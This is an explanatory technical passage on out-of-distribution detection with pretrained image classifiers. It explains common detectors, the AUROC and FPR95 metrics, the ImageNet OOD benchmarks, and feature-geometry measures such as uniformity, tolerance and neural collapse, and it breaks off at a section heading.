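# Predictors of out-of-distribution detection performance across pretrained classifiers

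## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a pretrained classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input falls outside the classes a classifier learned. An image classifier assigns every image a label from a fixed list, so a dog-breed classifier will name a breed even for a chest X-ray. Images from the classes and sources of its training data are in-distribution (ID), and images from outside those classes are OOD. If a detector identifies the OOD images, the surrounding system can call a person, switch to a safe state or withhold an answer.

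A classifier's confidence, taken at face value, is a poor safeguard against unfamiliar inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They also found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on correctly classified ones, even when both are high, and a detector can use that difference.

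### From pixels to class scores

Take one photograph and a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet-1k collection. Cropped to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, the photograph is a list of about 150,000 numbers. The backbone, which is the pretrained network without its final layer, turns this list into a feature vector $z$ of 2,048 numbers. (Swin-T, a small transformer network, produces 768.) A linear layer then computes one score for each class $c$, called a logit, from a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$:

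$$f_c(x) = w_c^\top z + b_c$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Both the direction and the length of $z$ affect the logits. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, leave out the bias and write the last layer as $\|z\|\,(W^\top \hat z)$, where $\hat z$ is the feature vector rescaled to length one. They interpret the direction $\hat z$ as representing agreement with each class, and the length $\|z\|$ as a factor that scales all the logits together and relates to the network's overall confidence. Some detectors use the length, while others discard it.

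A post-hoc detector is a scoring rule added to a trained model without retraining it. It combines numbers the network has already computed into a suspicion score $S(x)$ and flags the image when $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. Users can set $\lambda$ from ID images alone, commonly so that 95% of them score below it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) sorts 21 such detectors by what they take from the network. Seven work mainly from the logits or probabilities, four from the features just before the logits, and seven from both. Two more use earlier layers, and one uses gradients.

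### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector gives twenty ID images suspicion scores of 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and gives five OOD images scores of 12.5, 16.5, 18.5, 25 and 30.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image gets a more suspicious score than a random ID image. There are 100 such pairs here. The OOD image at 12.5 outscores twelve ID images, the next two outscore sixteen and eighteen, and the last two outscore all twenty. So 86 pairs are in the right order, and AUROC is 86%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

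FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold lets 95% of ID images through, so lower is better. With a threshold of 19.5, the detector accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images and three of the five OOD images, which gives an FPR95 of 60%. If one OOD image moves from 18.5 to 20.5, AUROC rises by only two points, to 88%, while FPR95 drops by twenty, to 40%. AUROC averages over all thresholds and FPR95 depends on one, so the two measures can rank a pair of models differently.

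Papers differ on which class they call "positive". Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the classes does not change AUROC, provided the scores change sign too. The choice does affect FPR95. If OOD is the positive class, FPR95 literally means the share of ID images flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

### Six detectors

With signs arranged so that a higher score always means more suspicion, the simplest rule is Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability (MSP), which looks only at the probability of the predicted class:

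$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c\, p_c(x)$$

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement, uses the logits before softmax has normalised them:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A three-class network with logits (10, 2, 2) and one with logits (5, −3, −3) give identical probabilities, but their energies are about −10 and −5. If familiar images tend to produce larger logits overall, energy retains that information, which MSP discards. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number received softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, which are nearly useless for telling them apart, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

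The other four detectors work on the features and compare a new image with the training set. In the nearest-neighbour rule of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, one first rescales every feature vector to length one, then measures the distance from the new image to its $k$-th closest training image:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \|\hat z - \hat z_{(k)}\|_2$$

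This rule requires no assumption about how the features are distributed. Sun and colleagues chose $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Mahalanobis distance does assume a shape. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. To estimate $\Sigma$, they pool the deviations of training features from their own class means. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

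$$S_{\text{MD}}(x) = \min_c\, \mathrm{MD}_c(z), \qquad \mathrm{MD}_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives more weight to directions along which the classes vary less. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the distance along a direction with variance 4, but 400 along a direction with variance 0.01. Lee and colleagues also perturb the input slightly and combine scores from several layers, which raises AUROC from 93.92% to 99.14% for a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as OOD data. Many later papers use the name "Mahalanobis" for the plain formula applied to the last features, so their results are not directly comparable with the original ones.

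The plain version has a weakness on OOD images that resemble the training classes. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, took a network trained on CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as OOD data, and split the distance into its separate directions. Along the 120 directions of greatest variance the OOD images lay clearly further out. Along all the rest they looked like ID images, but there were so many of these directions that their sum swamped the useful part. The fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to one background Gaussian fitted to all training features regardless of class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

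$$S_{\text{RMD}}(x) = \min_c \left[\mathrm{MD}_c(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)\right], \qquad \mathrm{MD}_0(z) = (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0)$$

In directions that do not distinguish the classes, the two Gaussians are nearly identical, so the terms cancel. In this experiment, AUROC rose from 74.98% to 81.08%.

Cook and colleagues replace the Gaussians with a normalizing flow. This is a second, smaller neural network $g$ that maps feature vectors invertibly onto a standard normal distribution $q$. Because the map is invertible, the density of any feature vector follows from the change-of-variables formula, in which the determinant accounts for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes space around that point:

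$$S_{\text{flow}}(x) = -\log p(\hat z), \qquad p(\hat z) = q(g(\hat z))\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial \hat z}\right|$$

The flow needs no labels and trains on features rescaled to unit length. With a ResNet-50 and photographs of textures as OOD data, this rescaling raised AUROC from 86.95% to 98.20%. Fitting the training features more closely does not make the flow a better detector. In one CIFAR-10 run, AUROC fell from 96.1% at epoch 0 to 84.4% at epoch 999, so Cook and colleagues stop training after a single pass through the data.

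| Detector | What it takes from the network | Needs training images | Needs their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Class scores, after softmax | No | No |
| Energy | Class scores | No | No |
| Nearest neighbour | Features, length one | Yes | No |
| Mahalanobis | Features | Yes | Yes |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Features | Yes | Yes |
| Normalizing flow | Features, length one | Yes | No |

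### The usual test sets

Most large studies use ImageNet-1k as the ID data. The standard benchmark in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a classifier trained on the 1.2 million training images. The ID test data are 45,000 images from the validation set, and the OOD images come from five other datasets.

SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1k was drawn. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, built it by inspecting every image and removing any that showed an object from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background. The distinctions can be fine. A northern elephant seal, for example, counts as OOD because ImageNet's "sea lion" class does not cover it. The iNaturalist test set has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species. Textures has 5,640 images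 of surfaces and objects that show one of 47 patterns, such as stripes. OpenImage-O has 17,632 varied photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD. *In or Out?* also reports ID objects in each of the four sets other than NINCO, in very different proportions.

Researchers class SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD and the other three sets as far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the known classes, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from them. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), reserved "near" for sets that differ from the ID data only in their classes, and "far" for sets that also differ obviously in style or domain. That test is hard to apply to ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet sets by how well detectors did on them. Detectors therefore do worse on the near-OOD sets by construction. Others draw the line elsewhere. Cook and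 colleagues, for example, count only Textures as far from ImageNet.

### Detection and accuracy under shift

"OOD performance" can also refer to how accurately a model classifies images of *known* classes when the images have changed. A classifier should still label a blurred photograph of a dog as a dog, whereas a detector should flag an animal that the classifier never learned. Zhang and colleagues call the ability to classify changed images OOD generalization and the ability to flag unfamiliar classes OOD detection.

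Generalization and OOD detection use different test sets. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes three common ones for generalization. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains sketches, paintings and cartoons of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-V2 tests whether a model stays accurate when the photographs were collected differently. Every image in these three sets has a correct label on the classifier's list, so accuracy is the natural measure. Detection tests include OOD images that have no correct label on that list, so they measure how well the scores separate those images from in-distribution ones.

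A property that predicts how well a network recognises altered images of known classes may not predict how well it detects new classes. For example, a network could become better at recognising sketches of dogs by ignoring texture, but lose a cue that would have revealed an unfamiliar object. Zhang and colleagues also test both abilities together in a "full-spectrum" setting, where the detector must accept corrupted and redrawn images of known classes while rejecting new classes. All the detectors they tried performed markedly worse in this setting than on the standard test.

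### Equal accuracy, unequal detection

Nearly every published model comes with a figure for its accuracy on ID data, but that figure is not enough to predict how well the model detects unfamiliar inputs. Cook and colleagues write that detection "may vary wildly between different classifiers of similar accuracy". Krumpl and colleagues, who compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, also call accuracy an unreliable indicator.

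Which classifier is better at detecting OOD inputs can depend on the detector. In Cook and colleagues' tests, Swin-T was more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet validation images (81.5% against 76.1%). With iNaturalist as the OOD data, the energy score had a higher AUROC on ResNet-50 (90.62%) than on Swin-T (85.13%), but the normalizing flow had a higher AUROC on Swin-T (92.15%) than on ResNet-50 (81.75%).

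Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) found larger gaps in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. They ran several detectors on 12 pretrained backbones and averaged FPR95 over the five OOD sets. ViT-L and DeiT3-L are both large vision transformers that were pretrained on a bigger image collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. With a nearest-neighbour detector, their average FPR95 was similar, at 34.3% for ViT-L and 35.9% for DeiT3-L. With a detector that uses only the largest logit, it was 29.8% for ViT-L and 65.9% for DeiT3-L.

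Candidate predictors of how well OOD detection will work with a given classifier include its accuracy, its architecture, its training data and recipe, and the geometry of its features, such as how widely they spread and how tightly each class clusters. Someone choosing a model can know or measure all of these without any OOD images. This is useful because nobody can collect in advance the unfamiliar inputs that a deployed system will receive.

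## How the geometry of a feature space is measured

The features of the ID images form a cloud of points. Measures of its geometry describe how widely the whole cloud spreads, how tightly each class clusters, or how many directions the points vary in.

Four invented unit vectors in a plane help show what each measure responds to. Two belong to class A and point at 0 and 20 degrees, and two belong to class B and point at 90 and 110 degrees.

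### Uniformity

Uniformity measures how widely unit-length features spread over the hypersphere, the surface formed by all vectors of length one. The formula comes from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniformity}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[e^{-t\,\|\hat z(x)-\hat z(y)\|^2}\right]$$

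Here $x$ and $y$ are two random images, and $t$, usually set to 2, controls how fast the exponential, a Gaussian kernel, falls with distance. Two unit vectors with cosine $c$ have a squared distance of $2-2c$, so with $t = 2$ each pair contributes $e^{-4(1-c)}$ to the average. Close pairs dominate the result, since a pair 20 degrees apart contributes 0.79 and a pair at right angles only 0.018.

The raw formula gives lower values when features are more spread out. If all features coincide, every pair contributes 1 and the logarithm is 0. If features spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, most pairs are nearly at right angles and the result is close to −4. Cook and colleagues flip the sign so that a higher number means more spread, and the uniformity values below do the same.

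The four example vectors form six pairs. The two same-class pairs contribute 0.786 each, and the four mixed pairs contribute 0.072, 0.018, 0.018 and 0.005. The average is 0.281, which gives a uniformity of about 1.27.

### Tolerance

Tolerance measures how tightly each class clusters. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, describe it as the mean similarity of samples from the same class, but the formula they print is slightly different:

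$$T_{\text{printed}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\hat z(x)^\top \hat z(y)\cdot \mathbf{1}_{l(x)=l(y)}\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{l(x)=l(y)}$ equals 1 when the two images have the same label and 0 otherwise, so pairs from different classes add nothing to the sum but still count in the average. With $K$ classes of equal size, about one random pair in $K$ shares a class, so the quantity as printed cannot exceed about $1/K$, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for ImageNet-1k.

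Wang and Liu report tolerances of up to 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so they presumably averaged over same-class pairs only, as their description in words suggests:

$$T = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\hat z(x)^\top \hat z(y) \mid l(x)=l(y)\right]$$

For the four vectors this version gives 0.94, the cosine of 20 degrees. The printed version, averaged over the six pairs, gives 0.31.

Cook and colleagues also give the all-pairs formula. The choice between the two versions should not affect the correlations in their survey, because every model classifies the same images with the same labels, which makes one version a fixed multiple of the other. The choice would matter in a comparison between datasets with different numbers of classes.

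High tolerance alone does not make features useful. Wang and Liu note that a network that maps every image to the same point has the highest possible tolerance, but its features cannot distinguish one image from another.

### Why the two conflict in contrastive learning

Both measures come from research on contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. The network receives two altered versions of each image, for example with different crops and colours, and learns to give them similar features while pushing the features of all other images away. Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of other images tends to infinity, the usual contrastive loss optimises both alignment, meaning that two versions of the same image get similar features, and uniformity.

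The loss for image $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_i) = -\log \frac{e^{s_{i,i}/\tau}}{e^{s_{i,i}/\tau} + \sum_{k\neq i} e^{s_{i,k}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{i,i}$ is the similarity between the two versions of image $i$, and $s_{i,k}$ is its similarity to another image $k$. The temperature $\tau$ is a number that the researcher chooses. To find out what it does, Wang and Liu calculated how the repulsion divides among the other images. Image $j$ receives the share

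$$r_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{i,k}/\tau}}$$

Suppose two other images have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to image $i$. The loss pushes the closer image away about 1.5 times as hard as the other at a temperature of 1, and about 300 times as hard at 0.07.

An image's nearest neighbours are often images that should stay close to it. The image nearest to a photograph of a dog may well be another dog, but without labels the loss treats it like any other image. A low temperature pushes such neighbours apart, which raises uniformity and lowers tolerance. A high temperature spreads the repulsion more evenly and keeps groups of similar images together, but the features then crowd into part of the sphere. Wang and Liu call this trade-off the uniformity-tolerance dilemma.

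They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at different temperatures. For each one they froze the features, trained a linear classifier on top and recorded its accuracy:

| Temperature | Uniformity | Tolerance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 3.86 | 0.04 | 79.75% |
| 0.3 | 3.60 | 0.18 | 83.27% |
| 0.7 | 3.17 | 0.33 | 82.69% |
| 1.0 | 2.96 | 0.37 | 82.21% |
| Infinite (limiting form of the loss) | 1.68 | 0.61 | 74.83% |

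Accuracy was highest at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3 on all four datasets tested. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) adapts the temperature during training because no fixed value serves both aims well.

The conflict between uniformity and tolerance depends on the loss, however. Wang and Liu also tried a version of the loss that pushes away only the nearest other images. On CIFAR-100, raising the temperature from 0.07 to 1.0 with this version roughly doubled tolerance, from 0.088 to 0.172, and barely changed uniformity, which went from 3.87 to 3.86. With the ordinary loss, the same change cut uniformity from 3.86 to 2.96. On CIFAR-10, the modified loss left tolerance at about 0.03 at every temperature.

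Most classifiers in OOD detection studies were trained on labeled images. Their loss has no term that pushes the features of two dog photographs apart just because they are different images, so there is no reason to assume these classifiers face the same conflict.

### Spread of features and spread of class means

A model can have both tight clusters and high uniformity as long as the clusters lie far apart. Wang and Liu describe the ideal as "locally clustered and globally uniform".

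How far a feature space can combine high tolerance with high uniformity depends on the number of classes. If each class shrinks to a single point and the class means are all at right angles, tolerance is 1, its maximum. (Networks approach a similar arrangement late in training, which is called neural collapse.) With 1,000 equal classes, one pair in a thousand coincides and contributes 1, while the rest contribute 0.018 each. Uniformity is then 3.95, almost the maximum of 4. With ten equal classes, one pair in ten coincides, and uniformity is only 2.15.

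On ImageNet-1k, a uniformity near 4 could come from features with no class structure or from perfectly tight clusters with well-spread means. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the spread within classes and the spread between them separately.

### Scatter within and between classes

Janiak and colleagues use two matrices for this purpose. Within-class scatter is the covariance of features around their own class means, and between-class scatter is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean:

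$$S_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i-\mu_{c(i)})(z_i-\mu_{c(i)})^\top, \qquad S_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_{c(i)}-\mu)(\mu_{c(i)}-\mu)^\top$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $c(i)$ the class of image $i$, $\mu_{c(i)}$ the mean of that class and $\mu$ the mean of all features. The two matrices add up to the overall covariance $C$. The matrix $S_w$ is also the shared covariance $\Sigma$ in the Mahalanobis distance.

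The trace of each matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, gives the total variance. For the four example vectors, the trace is 0.030 within classes and 0.485 between classes, so differences between the class means account for about 94% of all variation.

When features have unit length and classes are equally large, total within-class scatter and tolerance $T$ give the same information. The average squared distance of a class's features from their mean $\mu_c$ is $1-\|\mu_c\|^2$, and $\|\mu_c\|^2$ is the average cosine within the class, including each image paired with itself. Total within-class scatter is therefore $1 - T$, apart from those self-pairs, which have little effect in large classes.

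The full matrix also describes the shape of the clusters, which tolerance does not measure. Two models can have the same tolerance even if one has round clusters and the other has clusters stretched along a few directions. When features keep their original length, the trace also depends on scale, so doubling every feature vector quadruples the trace without changing the arrangement.

### The eigenvalue spectrum

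The spectrum of a scatter matrix is its set of eigenvalues, $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_d$, which are the variances along its principal directions. The more steeply the spectrum falls, the more the variation is concentrated along a few directions.

To summarise the fall in one number, Janiak and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithms of the eigenvalues:

$$\log \lambda_i \approx a + s\,i$$

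The slope $s$ is negative for any falling spectrum, so its magnitude $|s|$ is usually reported. If the eigenvalues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, each is half the one before and $|s|$ is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If all four are equal, the slope is 0. Janiak and colleagues also list a power-law exponent, which comes from fitting $\log \lambda_i$ against $\log i$ instead of $i$. Its values are not comparable with those of $|s|$.

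They interpret a steep within-class slope as a sign of tight clusters. The clusters are tight only in the sense that most of their variation lies in a few directions. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by 100 makes the clusters ten times as wide but leaves the slope unchanged, so a model with a steep slope can have low tolerance.

The slope is also awkward to compare between models with different numbers of features. If variance falls by a factor of 1,000 from the first direction to the last, at a constant rate, $|s|$ is 0.0090 for a backbone with 768 features and 0.0034 for one with 2,048. The fit also gives tiny eigenvalues the same weight as large ones, so directions with almost no variance can strongly affect the slope.

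Effective rank answers a related question: how many directions does the variation really use? Janiak and colleagues divide the total variance by the largest eigenvalue:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1}$$

If effective rank is defined as the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, four equal eigenvalues give 4, while 8, 4, 2 and 1 give 15/8, or about 1.9. Other formulas give different values for the second spectrum. The participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, is about 2.6. The exponential of the spectral entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, is about 3.1. The number of directions needed to reach 90% of the variance is 3. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula on the same matrix.

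### Local intrinsic dimension

The spectrum describes either the whole cloud or all classes pooled around their means. Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the features vary in near a single point. The difference matters when the cloud is curved. Points on a circle vary in two directions overall, but the circle is almost a line near any one of them, so the local dimension is 1.

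The estimate relies on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points fill a region of $m$ dimensions evenly, the number within a radius $r$ grows as $r^m$. Doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by four in two dimensions and by about a thousand in ten. Most of a point's neighbours in a high-dimensional region therefore lie at nearly the same distance from it.

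Janiak and colleagues estimate the dimension around a point $z$ from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The estimate is one divided by the average of $\log(r_k/r_j)$:

$$\text{LID}_k(z) = \frac{k}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\,(r_k/r_j)}$$

With $k = 4$, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7, while neighbours at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give 26. The formula recovers the right dimension because, when points are spread evenly over an $m$-dimensional region, $r_k/r_j$ is roughly $(k/j)^{1/m}$. As $k$ grows, the average of $\log(k/j)$ approaches 1, so the average of $\log(r_k/r_j)$ approaches $1/m$ and the estimate approaches $m$.

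Janiak and colleagues average this estimate over the dataset and set $k = 50$ for their main analysis. The calculation needs no labels. It uses only ratios of distances, so rescaling all features by the same factor does not change the result.

### A change that moves the measures but not the detectors

Uniformity and tolerance can both change while detection stays the same. Suppose we add one shared unit vector, perpendicular to the plane of the four example vectors, to each of them, then divide by $\sqrt{2}$ to restore unit length. Every cosine $c$ becomes $(1+c)/2$. All pairs move closer together, so tolerance rises to 0.97, indicating tighter classes, and uniformity falls to about 0.92, indicating less spread.

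Now give the same treatment to a new ID image at 10 degrees and an OOD image at 55 degrees:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Tolerance | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Total within-class scatter | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Total between-class scatter | 0.485 | 0.242 |
| Effective rank of the overall covariance | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, ID image | 0.174 | 0.123 |
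| Nearest-neighbour distance, OOD image | 0.601 | 0.425 |
| Mahalanobis distance, OOD image | 38.3 | 38.3 |

The squared distance between two unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$ was $2-2c$ and is now $1-c$. Because it is halved for every pair of images, ID or OOD, the nearest-neighbour detector ranks all images as before, and its AUROC and FPR95 cannot change.

With the Mahalanobis detector refitted to the new features, even the scores stay the same. Squared deviations from the class means halve, the variances in $S_w$ halve too, and the two effects cancel. No image varies along the added direction, so that direction contributes nothing. (Its variance is zero, so the calculation has to use a pseudo-inverse, which skips such directions.)

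The logits also stay the same if the last layer multiplies its old weights by $\sqrt{2}$ and gives the new direction a weight of zero. Accuracy, maximum softmax probability and energy then do not change either. A normalizing flow's scores may change, because its training can depend on the scale and position of its inputs.

Real networks can have a shared component of this kind. A standard ResNet-50 computes its features by averaging activations after setting negative ones to zero. No feature is negative, so the cosine between any two images' feature vectors is at least zero, and the overall mean lies away from the origin. A difference in tolerance between two backbones may partly reflect the size of this shared component.

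One remedy is to subtract the overall mean from the features before rescaling them to unit length. Both measures are then identical for the original and altered vectors. Effective rank, the log-spectrum slope over directions with non-zero variance, and local intrinsic dimension don't need this correction in this example, because the change shrinks all distances by the same factor.

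## Theory: when tight class clusters should help

Tighter classes should help detection only if the OOD features do not move inward too, as they did in the shared-vector example. A simple model of the scores shows how much this matters.

### Detection when both scores are normal

Suppose the suspicion scores of ID images follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and those of OOD images follow one with mean $m+d$ and standard deviation $t$. Let $X$ be a random ID score and $Y$ a random OOD score. The difference $Y-X$ is also normal, with mean $d$ and variance $s^2+t^2$, so

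$$\text{AUROC} = P(Y-X>0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. FPR95 follows in the same way. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is $m+1.645s$, and the share of OOD scores below it is $\Phi((1.645s-d)/t)$.

| Change | $s$ | $t$ | $d$ | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 2 | 92% | 36% |
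| Only the ID scores tighten | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 96% | 12% |
| Everything shrinks together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 92% | 36% |
| ID scores tighten and the gap halves | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 81% | 43% |

In the last row, the ID scores are twice as tight as at the start, yet detection is worse. Real scores are rarely normally distributed, so the exact percentages are only illustrative. But any detector has the same problem, because $s$ can be measured from ID images alone, while $d$ and $t$ also depend on OOD images.

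Training experiments have produced conflicting results. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) attributes reduced overlap with OOD features to compact, well-separated classes, whereas *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that forcing classes to be compact harmed detection.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is the extreme case of tight clusters. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020, in networks that keep training after they already classify every training image correctly. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, list its four properties:

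- **NC1:** the features of each class shrink to their class mean, so within-class scatter $S_w$ goes to zero.
- **NC2:** the class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
- **NC3:** the weight vector $w_c$ of each class comes to point in the same direction as its centred class mean.
- **NC4:** the network's prediction comes to match the class with the nearest mean.

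The arrangement in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. Its angle follows from the centred means of equally large classes summing to zero. If $K$ vectors have length one and every pair has cosine $c$, their sum has squared length $K + K(K-1)c$, which is zero only when $c = -1/(K-1)$. Three class means therefore lie 120 degrees apart, and a thousand lie almost at right angles to each other. The arrangement needs $K-1$ dimensions, which is 999 for ImageNet-1k. A ResNet-50 has enough, with 2,048 features, but a Swin-T has only 768.

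A common measure of NC1 is $\operatorname{tr}(S_w S_b^{+})/K$, where $S_b^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the between-class scatter. It is about 0.016 for the four example vectors, both with and without the shared vector, so it avoids the artefact that affected tolerance.

According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), theoretical work has identified collapse as a global minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, under mild conditions. Liu and Qin note that the trend towards collapse appears early in training. They prove that, under NC1 and NC3, each centred training feature converges to a multiple of its class's weight vector.

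The theorem covers only training images. Liu and Qin hypothesize that training never pulls the features of OOD images towards the weight vectors or outwards into the simplex, so these features should align less well with the weights and lie nearer the origin. They tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD data. By epoch 50, a detector that combined alignment with feature length reached an AUROC of 94.44%, compared with 91.27% for maximum softmax probability. This supports the hypothesis for one network and one far-OOD set.

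### NECO and the orthogonality condition

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, propose a fifth property, NC5, that does concern OOD images. As training proceeds, the mean of the OOD features becomes orthogonal to every ID class mean:

$$\frac{\mu_c^\top \mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|\mu_{\text{OOD}}\|} \to 0 \quad \text{for every class } c$$

Their evidence for NC5 is experimental. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, saved each network at intervals during training, and measured the average absolute cosine between the class means and the mean of an OOD set. The cosine settled at low values with both CIFAR-100 and house numbers as OOD data, and it was lower for the ViT than for the ResNet.

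The NECO detector uses this orthogonality. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the ID features vary most, and the first $r$ of them form the columns of a matrix $P$. The score is the share of a feature vector's length that lies in this subspace, with a minus sign so that higher means more suspicious:

$$S_{\text{NECO}}(x) = -\frac{\|P^\top z\|}{\|z\|}$$

Suppose the first two of three axes span the ID subspace. An ID feature of (3, 4, 1) has a ratio of 0.98, and an OOD feature of (1, 0, 4) has a ratio of 0.24.

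Ben Ammar and colleagues state a theorem that if NC1, NC2 and NC5 hold, then for some $r$ the OOD mean has a ratio of zero, while ID images have non-zero ratios. Their proof uses a lemma that projection preserves right angles. The lemma relies on $PP^\top = I$, which is true only if the projection keeps every direction. But the claim about the OOD mean does not need the lemma. Fully collapsed ID features vary only within the span of the class means, and the theorem already assumes the most important orthogonality, between the OOD mean and that span, through NC5.

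It also concerns the OOD *mean*, and Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that individual OOD images need not have a ratio of zero. Two OOD features at (5, 0, 1) and (−5, 0, 1) have a mean of (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to the ID subspace, but each has a ratio of 0.98. This kind of cancellation requires negative feature values, which a ViT can have but a standard ResNet cannot. If a ResNet's OOD mean were exactly orthogonal to the ID subspace, the features of every OOD image would have to be orthogonal to it too.

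Orthogonality does not always appear by itself. In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network to give uniform outputs on a set of auxiliary OOD images. The features of house-number images, which were not in that set, moved away from the ID clusters but stayed almost entirely in the ID subspace. They therefore added a loss term that enforces orthogonality. *BootOOD* (2025) likewise describes the angular separation that NECO relies on as a strong assumption.

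NECO's results vary with the backbone. In practice Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the largest logit, and they also report the ratio alone. These are average AUROCs over five OOD sets, with ImageNet-1k as ID data:

| Backbone | Ratio alone | Largest logit alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.51% | 92.99% | 94.05% |
| SwinV2-B/16 | 78.31% | 76.75% | 80.56% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.85% | 69.54% | 78.89% |
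| DeiT-B/16 | 60.10% | 75.86% | 77.44% |

On DeiT, the geometric part is not far above chance. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that DeiT's training, in which the network also learns from another model's outputs, may hinder collapse, but they did not test this. The figures are also optimistic because, for the main results, they chose $r$ separately for each OOD set based on detection performance on that set, which someone deploying a detector could not do for unknown inputs. For the ViT on ImageNet, the chosen values ranged from 140 to 490.

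### Directions that do not affect the class scores

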